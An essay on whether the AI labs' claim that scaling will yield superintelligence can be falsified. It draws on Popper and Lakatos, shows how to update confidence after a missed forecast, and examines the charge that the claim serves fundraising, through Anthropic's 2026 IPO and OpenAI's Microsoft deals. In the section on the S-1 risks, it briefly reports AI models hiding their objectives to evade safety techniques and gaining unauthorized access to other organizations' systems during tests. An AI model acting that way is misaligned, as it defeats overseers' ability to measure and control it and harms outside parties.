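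Dated forecasts answer part of this criticism. METR's time horizon, for example, is a measure that can be projected to mid-2027 if the trend continues. It also avoids much of the problem with IQ scores, because evaluators can see whether a model finished a task without deciding which mental faculty it used. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin agree that cognitive ability ultimately shows itself in reliable success. Forecasters have also named other achievements in advance, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Abilities are therefore not inherently unpredictable, and a defender of scaling can drop the claim that they are.

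A forecast tests a hypothesis only if the hypothesis implies the forecast. METR made its forecast by extending a line through past results. If that trend breaks in 2027, a believer in the strong hypothesis could still say that the abilities will arrive at a larger scale. Testing the hypothesis requires a forecast that ties a particular ability to a particular amount of compute, such as a hundred times today's. Nobody has published such a forecast for research judgment, the ability for which it would matter most.

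### Moving the date

Even a claim with a date can survive failure if its supporters revise the claim or its assumptions afterwards. Popper accepted some revisions. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune there in 1846. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it but never found it, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals were respectable because they predicted where a planet should be, which astronomers could check.

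According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought Marxism began as a scientific theory that made real predictions, and that when those predictions failed, its followers changed the theory only to make it fit the facts. Forecasters who miss a date for an AI advance can do the same by adding three years without explanation. A better revision would attribute the delay to models' inability to learn on the job and state how much they should improve at that by next summer, because that prediction can fail.

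Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, argued that believers in AGI mostly defend the idea poorly when their predictions fail. The article appeared in MIT Technology Review in October 2025, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Enthusiasts had expected a great leap and were disappointed, but they postponed their predictions rather than question whether language models could lead to AGI. Heaven thought this resembled a conspiracy theory, which has to be flexible enough to survive when things don't go to plan. The article also says that both promise a better future to those who uncover hidden truths and offer a hope of salvation.

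MIT Technology Review's article includes an example from outside computing. Jeremy Cohen, a researcher at McMaster University, studied People Unlimited, an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the others concluded that the dead must have done something wrong, so no death could count as evidence against the belief. "The general consensus was that every death was a suicide," Cohen said.

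Heaven didn't claim that AGI is literally a conspiracy theory, and he acknowledged that many believers have achieved remarkable results. Those results are the main weakness of the comparison, because AI companies have a product that anyone can test, while members of People Unlimited had no intermediate successes to point to. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told MIT Technology Review that "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI is around the corner. That was a strong claim in 2025, and it is much harder to defend after a year in which AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the same piece, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that the real article of faith is the belief that AGI won't happen, though he admitted that nobody knows for sure.

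The blogger internetofbugs makes a blunter version of the complaint in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, saying that no evidence affects the predictions of people who fear superintelligence, and that when those predictions fail "they just move the timeline". The post's example is the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. The team has said that its expected dates were already later than 2027 when it published, and have since become a bit later. This is a poor example, because the team publishes its dates and announces when they change, which lets outsiders check its forecasts. Forecasts can also move earlier. Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved several years earlier during 2026, which is hard to explain as an excuse for a failed prediction.

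It's reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence comes in. The trouble starts when the date changes and the speaker's confidence doesn't.

### Moving the definition

A speaker can also change what counts as success, rather than the date. Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" as a book title in the 2000s, and told MIT Technology Review that he had no especially clear definition and thought of it "more as a field of study, rather than an artifact". Definitions have since multiplied, and Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds that they range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superhuman life.

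OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show how much two definitions of AGI can differ within one company. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the definition that TIME gives, about outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But under an agreement between the two companies, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so they needed a more exact definition. In December 2024, The Information reported that the $100 billion profit measure came from an undisclosed 2023 agreement, which tied AGI to the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

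A product could meet the profit measure without meeting the charter's definition. The reverse is also possible, since a company might build AI that does most jobs but earn very little because of fierce competition. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, correctly call the profit measure "much more well-defined", but it is also much further from what most people mean by intelligence. Even that measure required some judgment, because it referred to the ability to generate the profits, not to profits already earned.

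The next change came in October 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue-sharing arrangement with Microsoft would last until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. Since OpenAI would benefit from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, it made sense to have a third party decide.

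The AGI panel resembles the jury in Popper's account of science. He knew that observations can be disputed and that researchers have to agree at some point to accept one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared this to the decision of a jury, which can be mistaken but follows clear rules. Microsoft's announcement didn't say what rules the panel would follow.

The panel apparently never had to meet. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. The day before the announcement,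 OpenAI had published a new statement of aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the statement gives AGI less weight than the charter did.

The October terms were a rare case in which declaring AGI would have had financial consequences and an outside check. Under the terms announced since, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will be the same whether or not it says it has reached AGI. Altman has already suggested that it has and that it hasn't, within a few months of each other. None of this shows that OpenAI changed the definition to hide a failed forecast, since companies renegotiate contracts for many reasons.

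The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker thinks better definitions won't help, because the idea of general intelligence is confused. Writing in the days of GPT-3, he complained that definitions of AGI were either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical. In his view, intelligence means using information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. That is a reasonable objection to ranking people and gods on a single scale of intelligence. But a forecaster can still make a testable prediction that one system will beat the best people at nearly every task on a long list, provided the list stays the same when the results come in.

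### Asking for more scale

A lab can also keep both the date and the definition of success, and blame a failure on too little compute. If a model disappoints, the lab can say that one with ten times the compute might succeed. It can repeat this after every failure, because the argument specifies only "some amount of scale".

In practice, proponents cannot answer every failure by calling for more scale, because the spending would grow too large. If hardware spending grows 2.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a lab that spent $1 billion this year would be spending about $9.5 trillion a year a decade from now. No investor can pay for that, so the plan would eventually require more scale than anyone can afford, which for practical purposes means that it has failed. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would delay this point.

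Attributing a model's failure to insufficient scale can also be fair. If its score on a task has risen steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, and the trend would reach the target after two more, then "we need a hundred times more" is a prediction based on evidence. If the score has been flat for the last three increases, the claim lacks that support, so a listener needs to see the earlier scores to judge it.

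### Monkeys, trees and research programmes

Critics have an older objection to treating progress as proof. "A History of First Step Fallacies", a 2012 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, describes the fallacy as the belief that any improvement in AI, however small, is a step along a continuous road to human-level intelligence. Dreyfus credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon, although the monkey's steady gains in height would end at the top of the tree.

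Popper also thought it was easy to find evidence for almost any theory, and that a successful prediction should count only if the prediction was risky. A higher exam score is good evidence that AI is improving, but it supports the claim about superintelligence only to the extent that people who reject that claim expected the score to stay low.

Bar-Hillel's own record shows the danger of being too sure where progress will stop. In 1960 he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was a story in which a boy finds his toy box, and "the box was in the pen". A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, since a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel said that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer work this out, but today's language models do it easily. He deserves credit for making a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, which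 many participants in the present debate have not done.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, offered a way to judge a body of research that has both successes and failures. He thought scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one bad result, and usually shouldn't. They work within a research programme, protecting its core and adjusting the secondary assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions prove true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain results after the event. His favorite example of success was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict its return, and it came back in 1758, after both men had died.

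Scaling fits this description well. The core is the belief that general methods and more compute will keep producing more capable AI, and the belt is the current recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the recipe and predicted Chinchilla's advantage before training it, which was progressive. The later move to reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because it was partly a response to the limited supply of text but has since brought large gains. As a programme for building more capable AI, scaling is clearly progressive.

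The argument has had much less success as a research programme for superintelligence. No one has yet used it to predict a measurable advance in research judgment or in learning on the job that then arrived on schedule. Lakatos set no time limit for such success. He thought a degenerating programme could recover, and that it was rational to stay with one as long as its supporters were honest about its record. Critics can therefore use his standard to judge whether a programme is doing well, but not to determine when a lab or its investors should give up.

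### Sceptics face the same test

Popper's criterion favors the sceptics in one respect. Their claim that scale alone will never be enough is universal, so a single superintelligence built by scaling alone would refute it. But nothing short of superintelligence can refute it, so a sceptic who wants to make a useful prediction before then has to name something less than superintelligence that AI won't be able to do.

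Newport's claim that superintelligence needs "many, many key technical innovations" is weaker because he doesn't say how many. If a lab built superintelligence in 2031 after three breakthroughs, a supporter of Newport's view could split each into parts and count a dozen. "At least five innovations as important as the transformer, and not before 2045" would be a testable forecast, though people would still argue about which innovations were important enough to count.

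Claims about "real" understanding are often harder to falsify. Pinker doubted that each larger GPT model would avoid the silly mistakes of the one before, and wrote that even if it did, this wouldn't show that the models were approaching AGI. His reason was a decent one, that scientists shouldn't try to settle a question about the human mind with a single benchmark. For example, GPT-3 needed around half a trillion words of training text, while a child speaks well after three years, and better answers wouldn't remove that difference. But this reason supports a claim about how people think, not about what AI will be able to do. Anyone who says that a model doesn't really understand a theorem it has just proved should say what a system with real understanding could do that this one can't.

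Williams sets a higher standard for sceptics. What he calls the superintelligence perspective holds that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. In his view, a responsible sceptic of this perspective doesn't call today's models fancy autocomplete, deny what they can plainly do, confidently predict that progress is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities depend on some mystery that machines could never copy.

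The remaining disagreement is about speed and scale. Williams starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history is such a claim. But he thinks no argument for scepticism is conclusive, so sceptics have to allow that their opponents might be right and give that possibility heavy weight in collective decisions. In his view, the strongest sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction of the predicted change.

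The most sensible sceptical position in the debate is that the superintelligence perspective is "directionally correct" but that progress will be slower than it predicts. This position is easier to test than most because speed is measurable. However, "directionally correct" would fairly describe the perspective whether superintelligence arrives in 2029 or 2129, and a sceptic who expects "slower" progress can be right in nearly every case. Sceptics, too, need to specify the rate they are comparing against and how much slower they expect progress to be.

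### One claim in four versions

Popper wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". The table lists such criteria for the labs' claim, with dates and thresholds invented for illustration.

| Version | What would refute it | What a supporter could still say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some amount of scale plus some further idea yields superintelligence. | Nothing | "Not yet" |
| 2. A frontier lab will build superintelligence by the end of 2035. | The end of 2035, if everyone agrees that it hasn't arrived | "It has arrived, by my definition" |
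| 3. By the end of 2032, one AI system will beat the best human teams on at least eight of ten research problems. An independent panel picks the problems after the system is finished, at least five have no automatic score, and the panel judges the answers without knowing whose they are. | A system that wins fewer than eight, or no system by the deadline | "It will pass in 2034", which is a new claim |
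| 4. As version 3, with two additions. The system will use a named method of continual learning and at most 100 times the training compute of the largest 2026 model, and it will win four of the ten by the end of 2029. Without the method, it will win fewer than four even in 2032. | Missing either target, needing more compute, or doing just as well without the method | "Another method will work", which is also a new claim |

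Version 2 depends on a word that lab leaders can redefine, though it looks much better than version 1 and is what they usually offer, if they offer anything. Version 3 removes most of this weakness, but it measures something narrower than superintelligence, and people could reasonably dispute whether ten problems are enough. It includes problems without automatic scores because AI does best where a computer can mark the answers.

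Version 4 is the only one that says what the missing step is and that critics could start checking before the final deadline. It would also be wrong if a system solved all ten problems without the named method, even though superintelligence might then be close, because it makes a claim about how to get there.

A more exact claim is less likely to be true because more of it can be wrong. If version 3 has a 30% chance of being true, and the rest of version 4 has a 20% chance of being right given that version 3 is true, then version 4 has a 6% chance. A lab leader can therefore believe version 2 and reasonably think version 4 is probably false. Popper saw this risk as a virtue, since a claim that rules out more is more informative. A lab that wants credit for knowing how to build superintelligence should have a version 4, even if it has little confidence in it.

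Refuting version 4 would leave version 1 untouched. It would, however, take away one of the reasons for believing version 1.

### How much a missed date should matter

Many forecasts in this debate, like Clark's, come with a probability. A miss doesn't strictly refute such a forecast, since an event with a 60% chance fails to happen 40% of the time. But a miss should still reduce our confidence, and we can calculate by how much.

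Suppose Anna is 60% confident that scaling plus some further ideas can produce superintelligence at all. She also thinks that if this route works, it has a 50% chance of working by the end of 2030. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the route works in 60, and in 30 of those it works by the deadline. If the deadline passes without superintelligence, those 30 are ruled out. The route still works in 30 of the remaining 70, so her confidence should fall to 30/70, or about 43%.

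In general, if *c* is the confidence beforehand and *d* is the chance of meeting the date if the route works, the new confidence is:

*c*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *cd*)

The size of the fall depends on how firmly Anna committed to the date:

| Chance of meeting the date, if the route works | Confidence before | Confidence after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no commitment to any date) | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 60% | 57% |
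| 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 90% | 60% | 13% |

The top row is the unfalsifiable claim, because someone who never commits to a date never has to change their mind. Popper similarly said that no observation could make it less probable that a spell for summoning the Devil exists. In the bottom row, someone says that success by 2030 is nearly certain. If they are wrong, they should lose most of their confidence in the route.

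Each missed date should lower confidence further. If Anna sets a new date each time, and each time thinks the route has a 50% chance of meeting it if the route works at all, her confidence should fall from 60% to 43%, then 27%, then 16%. It never reaches zero, so someone who still believes after three missed dates isn't necessarily irrational. But someone still at 60% needs to explain what else they have learned, and there may be a good explanation. A lab that missed its date but had gone from two to seven wins on the ten problems in version 3 would have evidence for the route as well as against it.

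A miss should also lower confidence in a short timeline much more than confidence in eventual success. Suppose Ben gives a 40% chance to a fast route that would meet the 2030 date nine times out of ten, 30% to a slow route that would meet it one time in ten, and 30% to neither working. After a miss, the fast route drops to about 7%, the slow one rises to 44%, and "neither" rises to 49%. His confidence that one of the routes will eventually work falls from 70% to 51%. Ben should move the date later, provided he also admits that eventual success has become less likely.

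The calculation works in the other direction when AI does something that sceptics thought very unlikely. Suppose Clara is 80% confident that superintelligence is many innovations away, and thinks that, if so, AI has only a 2% chance of reaching some milestone by 2028. She gives the other 20% to a rival view, under which the chance is 20%. If AI reaches the milestone on time, her confidence in the sceptical view should fall from 80% to about 29%. If she instead says that the milestone never measured real intelligence, she has changed her definition of intelligence.

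## The case that the argument is made to raise money

A company that must keep raising money benefits from a claim that missed deadlines can't disprove, and many critics think this is why the labs argue as they do. These critics describe a funding loop in which the promise of superintelligence brings in money, and the results of spending it make the promise look more credible. Much of this loop is easy to document, but it is harder to find out whether lab leaders believe what they tell investors.

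### How the loop works

Put together from several writers, the critics' account has four steps:

1. A distant prize of almost unlimited value justifies heavy losses now.
2. Investors' money buys scale, meaning chips, data centers and electricity.
3. The larger models are visibly better, and people read this as progress toward the prize.
4. The next round of fundraising is larger, because the next increase in scale costs more.

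The first step works even if success is unlikely. An investor who only wants to break even on average can pay up to *p* × *V*, where *p* is the chance of success and *V* is what success would be worth. If superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion to one company's shareholders, a 0.3% chance of it is worth $30 billion. If it would be worth $100 trillion, a 0.03% chance is worth the same amount. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so a large enough *V* can justify almost any investment.

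The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It complains that people who promised technical fixes in the past at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem, whereas AGI's promoters only assert that it will. It also thinks the promise of AGI protects the largest companies, because it sustains investment in computing infrastructure that few others can afford. In "AI Generated Business", a report the institute published in December 2024, the journalist Brian Merchant writes that companies like OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing.

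The institute's historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Its backers hoped for new military abilities and feared Japanese dominance in AI. They too relied on more computing power and data, and the programme failed by its own standards. But the loop can break, as it did in the late 1980s when the Pentagon's research agency sharply cut its AI funding after disappointing results. Today's results are much harder to dismiss than the ones that led to those cuts.

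O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that warning of catastrophe also benefits the people building AI politically. It makes them humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that O'Sullivan says requires huge investment, little regulation and control by a few people. This describes who gains from the warnings, but it doesn't show that they are insincere. Fire insurers gain from the fear of fire, but the danger is still real. O'Sullivan's own examples also fit the theory badly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, placed its strictest obligations on developers of the largest models, although the theory holds that the warnings help those developers avoid regulation.

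The fusion comparison explains why a missed date might not stop the loop. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, points out that many believers think society can't solve problems like climate change, so it should bet on AI to solve them. By the time the date passes, governments and investors will already have moved money away from clean energy, education and climate monitoring, so people can't just wait 18 months, see that the promise has failed and move on, as they could with most technologies. Donovan also recognizes the claim that a field can advance without first solving its hardest problems. In fusion, that claim has diverted money from the engineering.

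The comparison fails in one important respect, because a fusion company can't sell electricity until its reactor works, whereas a lab can sell a model that is far from superintelligent. Donovan's description of these models as "bad at math" is also very outdated.

No one has to lie at any of the four steps. Money buys scale, and scale improves models, so successful fundraising helps make premise 2 true. The weakest step is the third, where people treat any improvement as progress toward superintelligence, as Dreyfus complained.

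### Paying for a step nobody has found

The clearest example of the first step comes from Altman. In May 2019, at a filmed StrictlyVC event in San Francisco, Connie Loizos of TechCrunch asked him how OpenAI would make money. He said that it had never had any revenue, had no plans to make any and had no idea how it might. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said that was all right, but that he actually believed this would happen.

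Altman's remark turns premise 4 into a business plan, in which the AI finds the revenue as well as the missing step. Microsoft invested $1 billion two months later. The forecast was wrong in OpenAI's favor, since people found a way to sell the technology without an AGI's advice. The remark supports the critics' account of how the funding works, but not the suspicion that Altman was pretending, because he openly told a room full of venture capitalists that OpenAI had no business plan.

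Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is an even clearer case. When it launched in June 2024, its founders said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By March 2025 investors valued it at $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the AI Now Institute cites. The company had no product, so they were paying for Sutskever's reputation and for research ideas that he wouldn't describe in public. Some may have invested without believing in superintelligence, because they expected a larger company to buy the startup or another investor to pay more for their shares.

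### Losses, revenue and commitments

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 fit the first step well. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The figures come from financial statements that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in, and nearly half of the spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

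Anthropic's accounts fit this case less well. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it didn't depend on the next funding round to keep operating.

But Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports $750 billion in computing commitments, and Mowshowitz puts them at about $800 billion. $750 billion is about 11 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. If Anthropic misses certain payments, it could default on other agreements too. So even a profitable lab needs investors to believe in enormous growth.

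On November 19, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That sum is about 11% of the $750 billion. The share price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

That price doesn't prove that investors were paying for superintelligence. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. If it grew 45% every quarter for a year, revenue would be 4.4 times as high, and a $2 trillion company would be worth less than seven times its revenue. An investor could buy the shares at that price as a bet on superintelligence, or only because they expect many more businesses to use Claude.

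### What Anthropic tells investors about self-improvement

The plainest statement of the loop as an investment case is in the video Anthropic made for its IPO roadshow, the tour where a company presents itself to investors. Willison (2026) published extracts on November 11 from a machine transcript, because he could find no official one. In the section on compute, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company train an equally good model with less compute. With a 4x multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of compute needs only 25, or the same 100 units can train a model that would have needed 400. Brown says the multipliers stack, so a 4x and a 2x would together give 8x. This holds only if the two don't remove the same waste.

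Brown then says that as Anthropic approaches RSI, Claude will be able to discover multipliers "entirely by itself", and their number will grow faster and faster. He presents this as a competitive advantage that rivals will struggle to copy. As a more concrete example, he says that moving Claude to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but Anthropic's Mythos model got it running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help.

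Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the document that describes the company to prospective shareholders, in the same way. In his view, RSI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without RSI. This goes further than what Anthropic told the public in June, when it gave the date of the "Closing the loop" stage in its own development timeline as "20XX?".

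According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic amended the filing on November 2 to warn that it might soon reach the level of AI-driven progress that its safety policy treats as a threshold. It based the warning on internal measurements and its expectations for its next generation of models, and said that no existing model had crossed the threshold. It also disclosed that it had previously failed to notice a large acceleration in its research when it happened. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics can answer that such a filing promotes the company as well as disclosing information.

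The risk section is long even for an S-1. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also said that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment.

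These warnings broadly match what the company had been saying in public, and differ mostly in emphasis. On the roadshow, Anthropic presented RSI to investors as a source of cheaper intelligence, while in the risk section it described RSI as a reason that models might improve faster than the company could make them safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic considerably downplayed the danger in the filing and wanted to sound as much like a normal company as it could. Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. They can both be right, because Nolan is comparing the filing with those of other companies, and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere.

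Risk factors are weaker evidence of what a company believes than they seem. A company can get into serious trouble for leaving out a risk that then materializes, but rarely for including one that doesn't, so its lawyers have good reason to add more. Specific admissions are more informative because lawyers wouldn't add them just to be thorough. For example, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests.

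### What securities law treats as a promise

American courts use the term "puffery" for optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would base a decision on it, such as a boast that a company is "well positioned for growth". Investors can't win a lawsuit over puffery, but they can sue over a false statement of fact that would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

Brown's roadshow remarks include examples across the range:

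- Getting Claude to run on AMD's chips in three days is a statement of fact, and the company's records would show whether it is true.
- Calling the company's advantage "hard to replicate" is close to puffery, because nobody has said how hard.
- Saying that Claude will discover multipliers by itself is a forecast, though one without a date.

Puffery, like an unfalsifiable claim, is often too vague to prove false. A court would probably find, for example, that no reasonable investor had relied on Zuckerberg's statement that superintelligence was "in sight". A lab's claim is easier to sue over if it includes a date and a measure, so legal caution may explain some of the vagueness that critics attribute to bad faith.

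In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which include financial projections, plans and the assumptions behind them. If a company labels a forecast as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, investors generally can't sue if it turns out to be wrong. Even without the warnings, they have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can still bring a case.

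Congress excluded IPOs from the statute's protection for forecasts, and limited that protection to companies that already report to the SEC, which private labs don't. The statute therefore doesn't cover forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus or roadshow, though it can cover those the company makes now that it is listed. Courts also have an older doctrine, called "bespeaks caution", which does apply to IPOs. Under it, specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading, so the 94 pages of risks also help protect the company's forecasts.

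Investors who sue a company over a false statement in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still create liability if the speaker left out facts about its basis that would make it misleading, and so can an opinion the speaker didn't hold. If shareholders sued over a lab's forecast of RSI, the court might have to ask, as critics do, whether the people who made the forecast believed it, and could order the company to hand over internal documents.

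The SEC doesn't answer this question in advance. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy.

### Testing the charge

The timing gives some reason for suspicion. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its IPO filing, and three days later it published its essay on RSI. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public. But preparing an IPO takes months, and Anthropic talks about AI risk constantly, so some overlap was almost certain. Companies planning an offering also have a legal reason to say less, because the SEC can treat publicity that raises interest in the shares as an illegal early offer.

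A policy that Anthropic disclosed the same month gives the critics a better argument. In the technical report on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Anthropic said it would make Fable less useful to people working on frontier language models, without telling them. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said this was because recent models could speed up AI development, but the policy would also have slowed Anthropic's competitors while its own staff kept using its best model. Willison reports that Anthropic reversed the policy after an outcry from researchers. The company may well have believed its own explanation, but acting on that belief would have required very little sacrifice.

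Other decisions have cost more. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. A company interested only in sales would have been tempted to release it and call the problems minor. Still, the cost was limited, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and after the Hugging Face attack, another accident could have cost much more than a delay.

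Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a costlier example. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which it said would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. The dispute suggests that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, but it doesn't show whether the company's leaders believe that superintelligence is near.

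The staff's warnings are also hard to explain as salesmanship. When Hubinger agreed with Coxon in September, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in Shultz 2026, *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*). Talk of danger sometimes does advertise power, as critics often reply, but someone who wants more money to guard against a danger should at least claim to have a plan, and Hubinger said there wasn't one. The State of AI argues that no bank selling a $2 trillion company would want that headline in the weeks before a roadshow. Shultz still distrusts Anthropic's leaders and wants harder evidence from Coxon about what he saw inside the company, which is fair because a sincere warning can still be mistaken.

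Critics have financial incentives too. Shultz asks newsletter readers for paid subscriptions, and policy institutes that oppose the industry need donors who share their concerns. These sums are tiny compared with what the labs raise, and the critics' motives don't refute their arguments any more than the labs' motives refute premise 4. But anyone who discounts Anthropic's claims because of its interests should also discount its critics' claims somewhat.

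Ordinary revenue weakens the strongest form of the charge that the argument is made to raise money. In 2019 OpenAI had almost nothing to offer investors except the distant prospect of superintelligence. In 2026 Anthropic could sell shares on its sales alone, and talk of human extinction was more likely to frighten pension funds than attract them. But AI companies still need the promise of superintelligence to justify the scale of their spending.

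### Telling belief from a sales pitch

A statement is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company would be more likely to make it than a company that cares only about sales. Both would say that superintelligence is coming, so hearing it again shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether a company is sincere. Suppose a sincere company has a 60% chance of shelving a model that fails its alignment tests, and a company that cares only about sales has a 30% chance, because it wants to protect its reputation. Someone who thought the two equally likely should become 67% confident that the company is sincere after it shelves the model. These numbers are invented, but an act like OpenAI's should probably raise our confidence by only about that much.

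Private documents would be more informative. In March 2024, in response to a lawsuit from Elon Musk, OpenAI published early emails in which its founders discussed building AGI with each other as a serious goal. They had no product to sell at the time. But OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and they don't show what its leaders believe now. A lab's internal forecasts would support the charge that the argument is made to raise money if they gave much longer timelines than its public ones, and would weaken it if they matched.

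Executives' share sales might also help show whether they believe the argument. If they privately expected the promise to fail, they would have good reason to sell early, although people also sell shares to buy houses or give to charity. Control of the company matters too. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't simply force the company to put growth before safety, and it will be harder to blame them if it does.

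The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a stricter test in June, which Willison quotes. Howard said that if the lab with the best model says recursive self-improvement should slow down, it should stop using that model for frontier AI research while letting everyone else use it. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, and the rule would be hard to enforce. But a leading lab would give up a lot by following it, and a company that cared only about money would never agree to it. Anthropic still uses its models to develop their successors, though it says it doesn't intend to let Claude do this without meaningful human oversight.

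## How dated predictions have turned out

Outsiders can't easily tell whether lab leaders believe their own forecasts, but they can check whether the forecasts came true. A fair check counts only predictions with a date and a measurable outcome, because the others can't be proven wrong. It includes failed predictions and applies the same rule to sceptics, since saying in 2022 that progress was stalling was also a prediction.

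The choice of predictions can decide the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard, had settled five of its eleven predictions by September. It marked only one as a hit, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be extreme. Some of its grades are also harsh given the original wording. One of the four misses is Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, but Altman wrote only that we "may" see the first ones do so. Another is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he immediately added that it might take ten.

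### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a forecast with a probability is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier:

(*p* − *o*)²

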